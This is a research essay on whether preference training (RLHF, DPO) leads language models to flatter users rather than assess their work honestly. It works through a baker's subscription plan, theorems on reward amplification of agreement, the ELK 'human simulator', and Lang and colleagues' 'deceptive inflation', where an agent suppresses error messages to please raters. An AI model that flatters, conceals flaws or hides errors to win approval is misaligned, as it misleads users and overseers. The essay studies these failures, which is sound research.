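# Human approval versus truth: can preference-trained language models give honest assessments?

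## What preference training aims at, and what an honest assessment requires

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant because predicting the next words of a web page is a different task from following instructions. So developers train it further. In part of this later training, called preference training, people compare the model's responses, and developers adjust the model towards the kind that people prefer. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have all gone through some form of preference training.

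People ask language models to judge many things, such as a draft chapter, a plan for a shop, or their own part in a family quarrel. They would often want a human reader to give them a third-party assessment, meaning a judgement by someone with no stake in pleasing them. Preference training raises a doubt about whether a model can do this, because it trains the model on approval, meaning a rater's favourable judgement of a response, and people sometimes approve of things that are false. But people also tend to prefer right answers to wrong ones when they can tell them apart, so training on approval might equally make a model more truthful.

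### From comparisons to a chat model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how they trained InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. They began with GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text, and hired 40 contractors. The contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate such examples on about 13,000 prompts (the text a user types in). This produced the starting model, meaning the model before preference training.

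Next, contractors rated responses to about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, they saw four to nine responses, scored each from 1 to 7, and ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and each pair records which response the rater preferred. The team used these pairs to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response a rater would prefer.

The reward model gives each response a single number. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual way of tying these numbers to choices, the Bradley–Terry model. If response A has reward r(A) and response B has reward r(B), the predicted chance that a rater picks A is

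1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so a reward is not an absolute grade. A high reward means that raters would probably choose the response over the alternatives, for whatever reason.

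In the last step, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the whole sequence reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it learned from, and because the language model can otherwise collapse into a few high-scoring answers. The weight of the penalty sets the optimisation pressure, which is how hard training pushes the model towards high-reward responses. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly, so that preferred responses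 become more likely and rejected ones less likely relative to the starting model.

No step in this sequence checks a response against the facts, which affect training only through the raters' choices. Some other training methods do include such a check, such as running a program's unit tests or putting a proof through a proof checker. Developers call this kind of signal a verifiable reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) argues that when a verifiable reward favours wrong answers, somebody has specified the check badly, whereas a reward learned from preferences may favour them because it accurately reproduces what the raters chose.

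Raters' choices depend partly on their employers' instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' published documents, notes this reversal and finds no stated priorities for GPT-4 and OpenAI's follow-up work. The resulting model, InstructGPT, was nevertheless more truthful than GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source text, it made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These comparisons don't separate the effect of preference training from that of the written examples also used to train InstructGPT,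 but they are evidence against any simple claim that training on approval must make a model less truthful.

Ouyang and colleagues also relied mostly on approval to evaluate their models, having raters score the outputs. Raters who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of 40 people. But this agreement about preferences gives little evidence of whether the preferred responses were sound.

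Developers now combine preference data with other training methods and signals. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* (May 2025) describes imitation of ideal responses followed by reinforcement learning with reward signals from various sources. One source is users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 2025), so the rater can be the person whose plan is being assessed. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks. It also says that the later stages of training aim at the values in Claude's constitution, the company's written account of how the model should behave. The newsletter Interconnects argued in 2025 that preference tuning remained central to current models even though attention had moved to reasoning. Raters' approval is therefore one important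 influence among several on today's models, and findings about preference training in isolation may apply to them less strongly.

### Truth, judgement, belief and liking

A baker plans to sell bread by subscription and asks a chat assistant to comment on the plan. Advertising would cost £60 for each new subscriber, who would bring in £8 a month after other costs. The baker assumes that subscribers will stay for two years and so yield £192 each. If they actually leave after about four months, each yields £32, and the baker loses £28 on every new subscriber.

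A truthful response would say that the plan loses money, but the model may not know this. Based on what it learned in training about similar businesses, its best estimate may be that subscribers stay for ten months, which makes £80 and a thin profit. If it then tells the baker that the plan will probably make a small profit, it is wrong but still honest, because honesty means saying what one's own best judgement supports. We can treat a language model's own judgement as the answer it reaches when nothing in the prompt hints at what somebody hopes to hear.

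A rater with a few minutes and no retail experience compares two responses to the baker, one encouraging and one critical. She checks the baker's arithmetic, finds it correct, and picks the encouraging response because she believes the plan is sound. Another rater suspects that two years is far too long but picks the same response because he likes it more. It is warmer and better organised, and the critical one seems unkind. If the baker is the rater, using a thumbs-up button, the wish for good news is likely to influence the choice even more.

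Both raters' choices appear in the data as a win for the encouraging response. A reward model trained on that data cannot directly distinguish a sincere mistake from a taste for pleasantness, but the two need different remedies. More time, better figures or some knowledge of subscription businesses would correct the first rater. The second already had doubts, so he needs different instructions or a different question to answer instead. Improving what the raters know or how they judge would not directly improve the model's own estimate of ten months, unless their choices also taught it something about subscribers.

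These targets often coincide. A rater who knows the boiling point of water will believe the right answer and probably like it too. Assessing somebody's work is harder. The truth about a plan for a bakery, for example, may not emerge until the bakery has traded for a year. The rater usually cannot check the assessment, and the person asking wants a particular answer.

### What an honest assessment requires

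An honest assessor gives the same verdict no matter who asks. If the baker, a rival and a bank clerk each submit the plan, the wording may be kinder to the baker, but all three should come away with the same opinion of the plan. Although the baker's pride in the plan shouldn't affect the verdict, new evidence should, such as the baker mentioning having already run the scheme for a year with subscribers who stayed.

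The assessor must also give good plans different verdicts from bad ones. Its confidence should match its accuracy, so that about 80% of the plans it calls 80% likely to fail do fail. Finally, it must deliver bad news clearly when it is due. If a response praises the branding, the recipes and the local demand, and then suggests that the baker "may wish to revisit retention", it contains the fatal objection, but few readers would learn from it that the plan loses money.

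When these conditions fail, an assessor's praise can carry little information. Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that 30% of plans are good and that an assessor praises 90% of the good ones and 70% of the bad ones. Out of 100 plans, the assessor praises 27 of the 30 good ones and 49 of the 70 bad ones. Of the 76 praised plans, 27 are good, or about 36%. Praise should therefore raise an owner's estimate of the chance that their plan is good only from 30% to about 36%.

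The same assessor's criticism is more informative than its praise. It criticises 3 good plans and 21 bad ones, so a criticised plan has a 3 in 24 chance, about 13%, of being good. Its objections are therefore worth hearing even though it praises too freely. But it seldom objects, and 49 of the 70 people with bad plans go away encouraged.

The ratio between the two rates of praise determines how informative praise is. Here, praise multiplies the odds that a plan is good by 90/70, or about 1.3. If the assessor still praised 90% of good plans but only 20% of bad ones, praise would multiply the odds by 4.5 and raise the chance that a plan is good from 30% to 66%. Harshness alone would not help, because if an assessor praised 10% of good plans and 10% of bad ones, the chance would stay at 30% whether it praised a plan or criticized it.

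Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) that the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. This could mean that the model tells good work from bad more reliably, or that it has become somewhat more negative about everything. Only a test that includes work of known and differing quality can distinguish the two.

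### What counts as sycophancy

In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters the powerful for gain. AI researchers have mostly dropped the motive, which they cannot observe, and use the word for a pattern in a model's responses. A workable definition of sycophancy is shifting a response towards what the user believes or wants to hear, at the expense of accuracy or independent judgement. Researchers' actual usage varies much more. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and classified the behaviours described as sycophancy in two ways. The first is whether the response favours the user's position (a claim or an opinion) or the user as a person (their abilities or feelings). The second is whether it does so explicitly or implicitly, through framing, omission or tone. The table shows how many papers covered each kind of behaviour; a single paper can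 count more than once.

| | Position: checkable claims | Position: opinions and values | Person: abilities, character, work | Person: emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | Contradicts a correct answer to match the user's error (44) | Adopts or validates the user's opinion (30) | Praises the user's ability or work (12) | Endorses the user's feelings, warranted or not (11) |
| **Implicit** | Carries on without correcting a flawed premise (11) | Selects or frames evidence to suit the user's leaning (16) | Defers to the user or lowers the standard (1) | Offers comfort and avoids feedback that might hurt (5) |

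The best-studied form of sycophancy, by a wide margin, is giving way on a checkable fact. The baker's case mostly involves praising somebody's work, lowering standards and leaving out criticism, which few papers study. Only one of the 70 papers examined the quiet lowering of standards. Much of what researchers know about sycophancy therefore concerns quiz questions and arguments over facts, and applies only indirectly to the assessment of a plan.

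Ye and colleagues then surveyed 106 researchers who had published on sycophancy or related subjects. Nearly all (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, but they agreed much less about what it is. Each rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Switching from a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user pushes back had the highest average, 2.13, and unwarranted praise averaged 1.74. Leaving out feedback that might hurt the user's feelings averaged only 0.39, with ratings spread widely on both sides of neutral. A generally positive tone not directed at the user averaged −0.64. The averages across all 106 researchers were very stable, but the reliability of any single researcher's ratings was just 0.18, where 1 is perfect consistency.

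Experts rated behaviour that favoured the user's position as about equally sycophantic whether it was explicit or implicit (averages of 1.13 and 1.20), but for behaviour directed at the person, the explicit kind averaged 1.15 and the implicit kind 0.14. This contrast is somewhat fragile, since it lost statistical significance when Ye and colleagues counted all negative ratings as neutral. The sample also leans heavily towards academics (84%) and people working in the United States (68%), and the near-unanimous concern is not surprising because the team recruited people who had published on sycophancy and related topics.

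A model that softens its assessment of a plan by leaving out the fatal objection breaks the requirement to deliver bad news, whether or not experts call this sycophancy. The definition still matters to the person who wants the assessment, because such a model could score well on a test that measures only caving in to pushback. Differences in definition are also one reason benchmarks rank the same models differently. Company policy has a similar gap. Ye and colleagues read OpenAI's published specification as treating sycophancy mainly as a failure to inform accurately, and Anthropic's constitution as treating it mainly as a failure of character. In their reading, neither clearly addresses hedging, selective framing or omission.

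Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose that agreement is sycophancy only when it displaces independent judgement. Three conditions must all hold. The user gives a cue, which may be a belief, a preference or a view of themselves; the response shifts towards that cue; and the shift compromises accuracy, independent reasoning or due correction. To test the third condition, they ask whether a knowledgeable, honest and objective advisor would have said something materially different. Warmth, politeness and sincere agreement are not sycophantic by themselves. A response can be sycophantic without containing a false statement, since groundless praise or a missing correction is enough.

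The proposal gives sensible answers in the bakery example. If the baker writes "I've put my heart into this" and the response acknowledges the effort before explaining that the plan loses money, there is a cue and a friendly shift but no loss of judgement. If the same sentence makes the objection disappear, all three conditions hold. The comparison with an imaginary advisor is harder to apply to some questions than others. An evaluator can look up what a knowledgeable person would say about a disputed fact, but has to supply an opinion about a business plan or a quarrel, and evaluators differ. The comparison also tests competence, since a model that wrongly expects subscribers to stay for ten months would fall short of a knowledgeable advisor without being sycophantic. Requiring the response to have shifted guards against this confusion, provided that somebody submits the same plan with and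 without the baker's sentence and compares the verdicts. Li and colleagues offer a definition and a few illustrative cases, but do not measure how often responses meet the definition.

### Where the gap could come from

If models do praise weak plans too readily, one possible reason is that preference training itself favours approval over truth. On this account, people will always approve of some answers for reasons other than truth, and a model trained to win approval will learn to exploit those reasons, more so as the training gets stronger. In Ye and colleagues' survey of 106 experts, 88.7% agreed that preference learning is the primary cause of sycophancy, and 74.5% agreed that users prefer sycophantic responses. These are informed opinions, though, and 47 of the respondents had written papers included in the review. If the method itself is at fault, the bias should return under enough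 optimisation pressure even when careful, well-informed raters supply the comparisons.

The fault might instead lie in the data, where developers could correct it. Shapira and colleagues argue that optimisation amplifies an existing bias towards agreement, which must come from the learned reward and, before that, from the raters' choices. Developers can change the instructions that raters follow, as the reversal in the InstructGPT work shows. On this view, comparisons that reliably favour correction over flattery should produce a model that corrects people, without any other change to the method.

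Some of the inclination may already be there before preference training starts. The internet text a model first learns from is full of people agreeing with and encouraging one another. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, quotes a 2022 Anthropic study which concluded that RLHF "does not train away sycophancy" and may give models an incentive to keep it. This implies that the sycophancy was there before RLHF. If so, researchers should find the bias in the starting model, and cleaning the comparisons would stop it from growing but might not remove it.

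These explanations can all be partly true, and they interact. In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, the shift is larger when the starting model is more divided between agreeing with a false belief and correcting it. If the starting model would correct the baker almost every time, a biased reward has little to amplify.

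## Theory: when optimising for approval leads away from truth

Preference training takes the responses that a model already gives some of the time and makes the highly rewarded ones more frequent. Whether it moves the model towards the truth therefore depends on which responses are highly rewarded. Shapira and colleagues formalise this in a set of theorems about when training makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to endorse a false belief that the user has signalled.

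### How training reweights a model's responses

Their analysis begins from the usual training objective, with its penalty for drifting away from the starting model. They write β for the optimisation pressure, which is the inverse of the penalty's weight. If training solves this problem exactly, the chance of each response y to a given prompt becomes

(starting chance of y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward for y, and Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's responses. Dividing by Z makes the new chances add up to 1.

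Now take any behaviour that a response may or may not show, such as endorsing the user's false belief, and let g be 1 when the response shows it and 0 otherwise. After training, the frequency of the behaviour is the average of g × e^(βr) over the starting model's responses, divided by Z. Subtracting the original frequency gives

change in frequency = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z.

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Since Z is always positive, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when its covariance with the weight e^(βr) is positive among the starting model's responses. The same formula applies to behaviours other than sycophancy, and describes how training on approval makes a model more truthful when truthful responses earn higher rewards.

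Suppose the baker from the earlier example tells a model that subscribers will stay for two years. The starting model agrees in 20% of its responses and corrects the baker in the other 80%. For simplicity, all agreeing responses earn the same reward, and so do all corrections. The reward gap, meaning the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting, is +1. With β = 2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.25 to about 1.85, so the model agrees about 65% of the time. If the gap is −1, the same training divides the odds by 7.4, and agreement falls to about 3%. The table gives the rate of agreement after training at three levels of pressure.

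| Agreement before training | Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +1 | 40% | 65% | 93% |
| 20% | −1 | 8% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 1% | +1 | 3% | 7% | 36% |

A model that began by agreeing only 1% of the time rises to about 7% at β = 2, so at moderate pressure a biased reward has little to amplify in such a model. But the odds grow by the same factor wherever they begin, so a low starting rate delays the problem without preventing it, as the last column suggests. Only a rate of zero is completely safe. The same arithmetic limits how much training can improve truthfulness, because if the starting model never produces the objection that two years is implausible, reweighting its responses won't create it.

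Developers can also apply pressure without changing the model at all, by drawing N responses and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest. This procedure, called best-of-N, reweights responses by their rank. If U is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than a given response, the frequency of a behaviour changes by

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

With N = 16, the top-scoring response is 16 times as likely to reach the user as in a single draw, while a middle-ranked one is about 2,000 times less likely. Only the order of the rewards matters, so a tiny reward gap can distort the output as much as a large one. If every response that agrees with the baker scores even slightly above every correction, best-of-16 returns a correction only when all 16 draws are corrections, which has a probability of 0.8^16, or about 3%. Agreement therefore rises from 20% to 97%. If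 every correction scores higher instead, agreement falls to almost zero.

### From raters' choices to the reward gap

The discussion so far has taken the rewards as given, but in practice they come from raters' comparisons. The reward gap depends on the mixed pairs, which compare an agreeing response with a correcting one. If a rater picks the agreeing response with probability p, the log-odds for that pair are ln(p/(1−p)), which is zero for a 50–50 split, about +0.41 for 60–40 and about −0.41 for 40–60. Shapira and colleagues prove that if raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap equals the average log-odds over all mixed pairs, with each response weighted by how often the starting model produces it.

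An agreeing response can win most of its comparisons and still have negative average log-odds, because one correction that nearly every rater recognises as right can outweigh several mild preferences for flattery. Suppose that an agreeing response meets four equally common corrections. It beats three of them 60 to 40 but loses 5 to 95 to the fourth, which sets out the baker's loss in pounds. The three wins contribute 0.41 each and the defeat contributes −2.94, for an average of about −0.43. The reward gap is therefore negative, and training reduces agreement.

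The agreeing response in this example gets only 46% of the votes, so its defeat is perhaps unsurprising. But Shapira and colleagues prove that the same reversal can happen when agreement wins any majority short of 100%. For example, if four in five agreeing responses beat every correction 70 to 30, and the rest are so effusive that they lose 1 to 99, agreement gets 56% of the votes but the average log-odds are still negative, at −0.24.

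The average gap determines whether agreement rises or falls only when training is weak. As β grows, e^(βr) puts more weight on the best-rewarded responses in each group. In the example with the gushing responses, a model that starts at 20% agreement falls very slightly at β = 0.1, but rises to 32% at β = 1 and 52% at β = 2. Stronger training discards the gushing responses and keeps the moderately flattering ones. A developer who checked only the average gap would have expected an improvement. In the example with four corrections, strong training helps because it favours the correction that sets out the loss, and agreement falls from 20% to below 5% at β = 1.

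All of this describes an idealised training run. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern in them, and exact optimisation of the result. They relax one other assumption, that raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model cannot reproduce the choices perfectly, the gap is still at least the average log-odds minus ε/(δ(1−δ)). Here ε is the average error in the predicted chances for mixed pairs, and all the chances lie between δ and 1−δ. With chances between 10% and 90% and an average error of two percentage points, the amount subtracted is 0.22. A uniform 60–40 preference for agreement would then guarantee a positive gap, but a 55–45 preference, with log-odds of 0.20, would not. They also construct an example of four responses with inconsistent preferences among them, where the average log-odds are +0.32 but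 the learned gap is −0.07.

The analysis also assumes that training adjusts the responses to each prompt separately. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so learning to flatter poets could make it flatter bakers too, and learning honesty on arithmetic could make it more honest about plans. The theorems don't cover either effect. The formula for best-of-N is more reliable because it describes the sampling procedure exactly, apart from ties.

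For assessing work, the theory's most awkward simplification may be its binary measure of agreement. The results about raters' comparisons classify every response as either agreeing or correcting, but it is hard to classify a response like the earlier one, which buried the baker's retention problem under praise. The general covariance formula would work with a graded measure, but somebody would still have to assign the grades. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that selective framing makes it difficult to tell neutrality from soft endorsement.

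### Raters who like agreement

The theorems don't explain why raters' comparisons would favour a false belief. One possible reason is that raters like agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may prefer a response that is supportive or saves the user's face, even when the rater doesn't share the user's belief.

This kind of bias has no fixed direction on any topic. One baker may be convinced that subscribers never leave, and another that subscriptions never work. If raters prefer the agreeable response to each, the average log-odds are positive for both prompts. Collecting prompts from both sides of a dispute therefore doesn't cancel the bias, because the reward model can learn from both sides that agreement is good.

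### Raters who cannot check

A rater who isn't swayed by flattery can still reward a false answer if she can't tell that it is false. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines an extreme version of this problem, using a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people approve the sequences whose forecast video looks good. Some of these sequences keep the diamond safe. Others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video looks the same. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, but the people judging the video don't have that information.

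An obvious remedy is to train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply the right answers for simple cases, in the hope that the reporter will also answer truthfully in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both score perfectly on error-free training data, because they give the same answers whenever people are right. The "direct translator" translates the predictor's internal account of what happened into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer, so it reports that the diamond is safe when people are fooled into thinking so.

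Mistakes in the training data make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and so fits the data better. Careful raters would remove this advantage, but the simulator would still fit the data as well as a model that answers truthfully. A model trained to assess business plans faces a similar ambiguity. On plans that raters can judge well, its own best estimate and a forecast of the rater's opinion lead to the same verdict. On a plan with a subtle flaw, only its own estimate would reveal the flaw.

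Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a training strategy fails. They don't claim that training would produce the human simulator, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would find. Getting training to favour a truthful reporter has proved difficult, though. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or are sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state. A reporter could earn this reward by using that internal state as a random seed to choose which of the situations consistent with the video to describe. Its answers would then vary without being any more truthful.

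Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) modelled the problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, a rater sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever outcome has the higher expected value under that belief. Standard preference training treats the rater as if she had seen everything. They prove that when what she sees is fully determined by what happened, the AI learns to maximise how good things look to her.

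Some invented figures show how this could affect a review. Suppose an accurate review of a flawed plan is worth 5 to its reader. A clean review, meaning one that names no flaws, is worth 10 if the plan is sound and −10 if the review conceals a flaw. A rater can't tell these two cases apart, so if she thinks the chance of a concealed flaw is h, she values a clean review at 10 − 20h. Whenever h is below 25%, she prefers it to an accurate review that names a flaw. At h = 10%, she values a review that conceals a flaw at 8, which is 18 more than it is worth.

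A suspicious rater creates a different problem. At h = 40%, she values a short, clean review at only 2, even when the plan is sound and the review is worth 10. A long review that proves there is nothing to hide takes an afternoon to read and may be worth only 7, but she will prefer it.

Lang and colleagues call the concealment "deceptive inflation" and the excessive proof "overjustification". A model shows deceptive inflation if raters overestimate its results more than the truly best model's, and it looks better to them as a result. It shows overjustification if raters underestimate its results less than the truly best model's, but its results are actually worse. Their main theorem is that if the approval-maximising model is not truly the best, and the truly best model does not maximise approval, then the approval-maximising model must show at least one of these faults. They define deception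 as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not the model intends to. They argue that the same faults arise under direct preference optimisation.

Their examples involve an agent that installs software while the rater reads a log. The agent can suppress error messages, and training favours this if the rater isn't suspicious enough of a missing message. In simulations with an artificial rater, the trained agent switched from suppressing error messages to installing the software openly at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

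These failures are not inevitable. If the rater knew exactly how the trained model behaved and reasoned perfectly about it, she would discount clean reviews by the right amount, and the approved behaviour would also be the best. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic and focus instead on adjusting the training to allow for what the rater can see. In three of four simulated cases, training with this adjustment found the best behaviour where standard training had failed. It failed in the fourth because the comparisons were consistent with more than one account of the rater's values, and more data of the same kind could not have resolved the ambiguity. When no such ambiguity remains, the comparisons determine the true values up to a constant, and small errors about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the result. The main practical obstacle is that somebody must specify what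 raters believe about the things they can't see.

### Raters who are judging a verdict on themselves

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on users' ratings of responses to their own prompts produces more sycophantic models than training on independent people's ratings. A user might, for example, press the thumbs-up button under an assessment of her own plan. They base the conjecture on what they call self-agreement, a rater's tendency to favour responses that match her own beliefs. A user who sincerely expresses a misconception in her prompt also holds it when she rates the response, while an independent rater may not.

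The other two sources of bias are probably also stronger with assessments. Besides hoping for good news, the baker is less able to check the criticism, since he would presumably have written a different plan if he could see that two years was too long. But he knows his own customers, so he will sometimes be right to reject a correction that would impress an outsider.

Shapira and colleagues don't test the conjecture. A direct test would be to collect two sets of ratings for the same responses, one from the people who wrote the prompts and one from strangers, and train a model on each. Even if the conjecture is true, using strangers as raters would not fully solve the problem, because they share common misconceptions and may feel sorry for the baker.

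### Yes men and paid auditors

Economists studied the same problem in firms long before chat models existed. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) examines firms that rely on a supervisor's subjective judgement to reward workers. Suppose a supervisor asks an analyst to estimate next year's sales. She can't observe the true answer, so she judges his work partly by comparing it with her own opinion. If his pay depends on her judgement, he gains by shading his estimate towards what he thinks she believes, even if she doesn't like flattery. The pressure to conform arises because the firm needs to make the analyst work hard but has no objective way to tell whether he did. Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay, and accept less effort, to keep its workers honest.

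Firms put up with subjective evaluation because, as Prendergast (1999) explains in a later survey, it is difficult to write every aspect of a complex job into a contract, and paying for only some of the tasks draws effort away from the others. Developers of language models face a similar problem. They can check whether a model adds up the baker's costs correctly, but rewarding only that would make the model good at sums without training it to give a sound verdict on the plan.

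However, the trade-off between effort and honesty may depend on the contract. In reply to Prendergast, Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) argued in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that an optimally designed contract can induce the worker both to exert effort and to report truthfully. Preference training raises a similar question about whether the problem is approval itself or only a poor way of using it.

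A large field experiment tested a redesign of this kind on human assessors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor, whom the plant chose and paid. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 such plants over two years and randomly assigned about half to a reformed system. To measure misreporting by the auditors, they had independent engineers re-measure the same pollutants in the same places at a sample of plants, usually within a couple of weeks.

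Audit reports under the old system were close to worthless. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulate air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% of the plants they checked exceeded it. Auditors also reported 73% of their particulate readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), well below the estimated cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably didn't take them.

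Under the reform, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Engineers rechecked a random 20% of readings without warning. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the reformed system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the reformed plants, so the improvement is unlikely to have come from better auditors joining the scheme. In response, the plants cut average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Some misreporting remained, as auditors at the reformed plants still put 39% of their particulate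 readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' measurements.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments mattered, but this comparison over time is weaker evidence than the randomised one. The researchers also argue that the changes depended on one another. If plants had still chosen their auditors, for example, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable despite the rechecks.

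An auditor can understand who pays him and decide to lie, whereas preference training can make flattering responses more frequent without any such motive. The experiment is still a useful comparison. Assigning and paying auditors centrally is rather like replacing users' ratings of the assessments they receive with ratings from independent people, and the rechecks resemble a verifiable reward applied to a sample of cases. Encouragingly, a package of changes that included rechecking one reading in five removed most of the false reports. But a smokestack can be measured within days, while the bakery's plan may take a year to succeed or fail, and no instrument measures the quality of a draft chapter.

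### Can preferences separate "better" from "more agreeable"?

Each result so far is conditional. Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, makes the much stronger claim that sycophancy is built into any training based on people's choices of the better response. On this view, quality depends on accuracy, tone, detail and many other features, and the right amount of each depends on all the others and on who is asking. A choice between two responses reduces this judgement to one bit of information. Agreement with the user is a simple surface feature that is not lost in this reduction, so the model learns it, and Cheng argues that no amount of preference data can remove the problem. Cheng proposes asking people what is wrong with a response instead. Errors, Cheng says, are discrete and checkable, and each new prohibition narrows the range of permitted responses until nearly everything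 left is acceptable.

Cheng's position paper has no experiments or formal proof, and its claim about preference data conflicts with the theorems. A single comparison doesn't show how much more raters value one response than the other, but under the Bradley–Terry model this can be worked out from how often each response wins over many comparisons. Lang and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that unlimited comparisons determine the values behind raters' choices, up to a constant, when raters see everything and choose according to this model. Cheng cites Shapira and colleagues in support, but their condition also implies that preference training reduces sycophancy when raters favour corrections strongly enough to make the reward gap negative. When they measured the gap on real reward models, it was positive for only about 30–40% of prompts.

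A defender of Cheng could reply that human raters will always have some weakness for agreement, whatever an idealised rater would do. That may be so, but this weakness isn't a logical consequence of asking for preferences. The outcome then depends on how strong the weakness is, which researchers can measure and try to reduce.

Asking what is wrong with a response also leaves two of the three sources of bias in place. A rater who mistakenly believes that subscribers stay for two years will mark the correction as an error. The baker, asked to find fault with a critical review of the bakery, will find many faults. Almost anyone can look up the errors Cheng gives as examples of checkable ones, such as naming the wrong capital city. The paper's leading example of successful negative training comes from mathematics problems, where the trainer knows which answers are incorrect. That result may be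 due more to the reliable check than to the penalties.

The question might still help with raters who can judge a response but are swayed by how pleasant it is to read, since looking for faults directs their attention elsewhere. Cheng offers no test of this. Cheng's main prediction is that more capable models will be less sycophantic and give shorter, denser responses, but this could be true for many reasons unrelated to how raters phrase their judgements.

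Prohibitions are also poorly suited to assessment. A model that declined to comment on any plan would break no rule against false statements, but it would be useless to the baker. Cheng accepts that qualities such as helpfulness and tone may be hard to define through prohibitions, and suggests keeping preference training for those while using prohibitions for facts and logic. Assessing a plan requires both methods, because a prohibition can catch an error in the baker's arithmetic, but deciding whether a thin profit justifies a year's work requires a judgement of better and worse.

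## What raters and reward models reward

Researchers have measured how much raters favor agreement by examining the choices raters recorded, and by comparing how trained reward models score responses that agree with a mistaken user and responses that correct the mistake.

### The first measurements

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, writing quality and empathy. Two of the features concerned agreement with beliefs that the user had stated or implied.

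The team then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the rater's choice from all the features and estimates the effect of each with the others held constant. Without this step, raters might seem to reward agreement when they were rewarding the friendlier tone that often comes with it. The regression predicted 71.3% of unseen choices correctly, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data, so the 23 features captured roughly as much as a large network could learn from these choices.

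Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of a rater's choice, but no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favored truthful responses. These two preferences conflict when the user's belief is false, and the regression alone doesn't show which has the larger effect.

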